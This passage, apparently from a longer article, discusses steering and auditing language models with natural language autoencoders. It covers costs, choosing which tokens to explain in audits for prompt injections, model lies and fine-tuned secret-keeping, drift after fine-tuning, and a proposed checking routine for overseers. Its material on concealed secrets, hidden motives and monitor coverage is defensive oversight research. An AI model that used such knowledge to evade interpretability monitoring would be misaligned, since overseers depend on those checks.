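The effects of steering are harder to reproduce than the steering vectors. The reward experiment on Opus didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. In the VERS experiments, Vitenko ran the same policy twice on the same 400 questions, and between runs the token savings differed by 2 percentage points and the accuracy loss differed by 1 point. A second party should therefore compare rates over many samples and not expect identical outputs.

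Access is another obstacle. Anthropic released trained pairs for open models only, so outsiders can't recompute the vectors for Opus.

The easiest way to try the released pairs is on Neuronpedia. Users can load a prepared scenario, such as the rhyming couplet, or start their own chat. They then select tokens by hand or have the site select them, and can show or hide the formatting tokens. The site displays the verbalizer's explanations with a warning that they may be wrong.

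Lin and Chanin announced in May 2026 that users could edit the assistant's message as well as their own. In their example, they change "cat" to "dog" in the assistant's reply and then request an explanation of "dog". This edits the text that the target model processes, not the explanation. They describe the reconstructor as a scoring tool, and the site's menu lists steering separately. To steer with an edited explanation, users must download a pair and run the loop themselves.

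### What reading costs

An edit needs only one explanation and two runs of the reconstructor, or a few times that if the editor averages over several samples. Most of the work comes earlier, in finding a sentence worth editing.

A Claude pair generates about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and Anthropic also rules out large-scale monitoring of a model in training. Explanations from the released pairs are shorter, averaging 130 tokens, but the same transcript would still require 1.3 million. Explaining it through Neuronpedia's API, which by default allows 120 requests an hour and up to 16 tokens per request, would take more than five hours.

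One way to save money is to explain averaged activations. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version of the verbalizer to do this, and it could cover the transcript with 157 explanations, one for every 64 tokens. The drawback for editing is that its reconstructor rebuilds the average activation of a window, so an edited explanation would give a direction for the whole window instead of for any one token. They did not test steering with this version.

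### Choosing which tokens to read

The alternative is to explain only the most promising tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* studied how to find them by explaining every token in four sets of transcripts, which took 4.7 million explanations from the released pairs. Two of the sets contained prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text the model processes. Another contained lies by the model, and the last came from models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. A judge model read each explanation in isolation and decided whether it concerned the threat.

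In OpenPromptInjection, one of the injection sets, tokens inside the attacker's text were 13 to 66 times as likely to get a relevant explanation as other tokens in the same message.

The researchers then tested 13 signals that might identify such tokens in advance, including the model's uncertainty about the next word, but none worked in every case. High uncertainty was a sign of a secret word, for example, but tokens with high uncertainty were less likely to belong to an injected instruction, because those instructions are fluent and easy to predict.

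A simpler method beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and model, and it didn't require running the target model. It used only a token's place in the chat, meaning whose message it was in, whether it belonged to the formatting between messages, and how far along it was.

The next table shows what happens when an auditor reads 5% of the tokens. An audit succeeds if it turns up at least one relevant explanation, or at least three in the last column. The figures are shares of the success rate from reading every token:

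| Transcripts | Chosen by place in the chat | Chosen at random | By place in the chat, three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust (human-written attacks) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Tensor Trust was easy because the judge counted the explanations of most of its tokens as relevant. Lies were harder to find, with a share of 81.3%, because the evidence was spread over whole conversations. The last column matters because a careful auditor wants more than one relevant explanation, since claims that recur are more likely to be true. On two of the three sets, getting more than one would take a larger budget.

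These savings may not carry over to long agent transcripts. Median transcript lengths ranged from 74 to 264 tokens, and the method learned from labelled examples of the same threat. The judge also assessed relevance rather than truth.

A further problem for steering is that the best token to read may not be the best one to change, as Ma and Rui found with rhymes in two open models, so an editor may have to try several tokens.

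### Fine-tuned versions of the model

A company may fine-tune a model several times after someone has trained a pair for it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues propose a cheap check before reusing the pair, called the activation shift:

shift = ‖h′ − h‖² / spread

Here h is the original model's activation, h′ is the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token, and both have the same length. The spread is how much the original model's activations vary across neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing at that point, and a shift of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as activations on neutral prompts typically are from their average. Measuring the shift takes only a forward pass through each model and no explanations.

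They compared the shift with the change in FVE on 20 secret-keeping versions of each model. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE, on neutral prompts and on prompts asking for the secret:

| Model | Shift, neutral | Shift, secret | FVE change, neutral | FVE change, secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
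| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

An overseer who tested only neutral prompts would be falsely reassured, because the shift was three to five times as large on the subject of the fine-tuning. A large shift is a warning, but it doesn't reliably predict how much FVE is lost. Gemma 3 27B had a shift of 0.516 and lost little, while the Llama pair lost more FVE than the others for the same amount of shift.

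The explanations can also reveal what fine-tuning added to a model. In the token-selection study, copies of a model, each fine-tuned with its own secret word, received the same prompts, none of which contained a secret word. At tokens where the copies had processed identical text, explanations named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Hints in the replies can't explain this, because the text up to those tokens contained none.

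Neither group tested whether edited explanations still steer a fine-tuned model correctly. If a pair stops working, there may be an easier fix than training another one. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes fell to near chance after 1,500 more training steps. An affine map from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes in all nine tests, without any labelled examples. VERS used similar maps to steer larger models, so such maps might also keep an NLA usable after an update.

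### Readable text and misplaced trust

The interface's main advantage is that people can argue about an edit in ordinary language. They can also compare thousands of edits, or have another model search the logs for edits that remove mentions of oversight. Models can already make some use of explanations. In Anthropic's test with the model trained to hide its motive, agents that had explanations but no training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

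Describing an edit in a clear sentence risks making testing seem unnecessary. A log entry that reads "even is rewarded → even is penalized" looks like a full explanation of why Opus switched to odd numbers, but removing the reward might have been enough to cause the switch. With an unlabelled vector, it is obvious that someone has to find out what it does.

Šekrst and Geld note that the tool's developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, backed every case study with a separate method, such as inspecting the training data. Even so, Šekrst and Geld argue that the evidence on test awareness supports only the claim that some internal state exists, and doesn't check whether the verbalizer describes that state correctly. An overseer who approved an edit just by reading it would be applying a much lower standard than the developers did.

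The edited text is still worth keeping as a record of what the editor wanted and where the vector came from, but the description of what the vector does should be based on tests.

### Changing the prompt instead

An overseer who wants Opus to expect a penalty for even numbers could write that in the system prompt. The instruction is already in English, ordinary logs preserve it, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test without training an NLA. As with edited explanations, the wording may not have the intended effect, because models don't always follow instructions. But people already know this about instructions, and the words reach the target model without passing through a second model. In the VERS experiments, a plain request for concision was a strong alternative to steering.

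Overseers should therefore use a prompt by default and edit an explanation only for a specific reason. They might want to adjust the strength of a change or limit it to one token. They might also want to correct an assumption without mentioning it, which a prompt can't do. If a model has wrongly inferred that a user is Russian, an instruction to ignore that idea adds the word "Russian" to the model's input. An edit could try to remove the assumption without adding any text. Language switching would be a good test case, since the explanations mentioned the wrong language well before the model used it.

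### A proposed checking routine

The following routine is a proposal. It combines tests from the experiments described so far, and its value as a whole is untested.

1. Save every item in the log entry, along with the vector itself. Sample several explanations of the activation and keep them all.
2. Check the sentence before editing it. If it concerns the source text, compare the two. If it concerns the model's internal state, see whether the claim recurs at nearby tokens but not in unrelated texts, and look for evidence from outside the NLA.
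3. Have someone else confirm that the edit changes only the intended claim, especially if a model wrote it.
4. Measure the edit direction before rescaling it. Compare it with directions from paraphrases and from the reconstructor as it was after the warm start.
5. Write down the expected effect and the largest acceptable loss. Then steer with the edit, with an unrelated edit at the same strength, and with a pair of hand-written texts. Try the same change as a prompt.
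6. Test tasks that the edit shouldn't affect, in more than one language.
7. Give the log to a second party, who recomputes the vector and repeats the tests on the deployed version of the model.

An edit can fail some of these checks and still be useful. If hand-written texts steer equally well, the result shouldn't be logged as evidence that the original explanation was true. If paraphrases steer the model in different ways, the vector should be described in the log by its measured effects, with the wording kept only as a record of how it was made.

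A researcher trying out an idea on one prompt could stop after the fourth step. A vector applied in every conversation needs all seven steps, plus retesting whenever the model changes.
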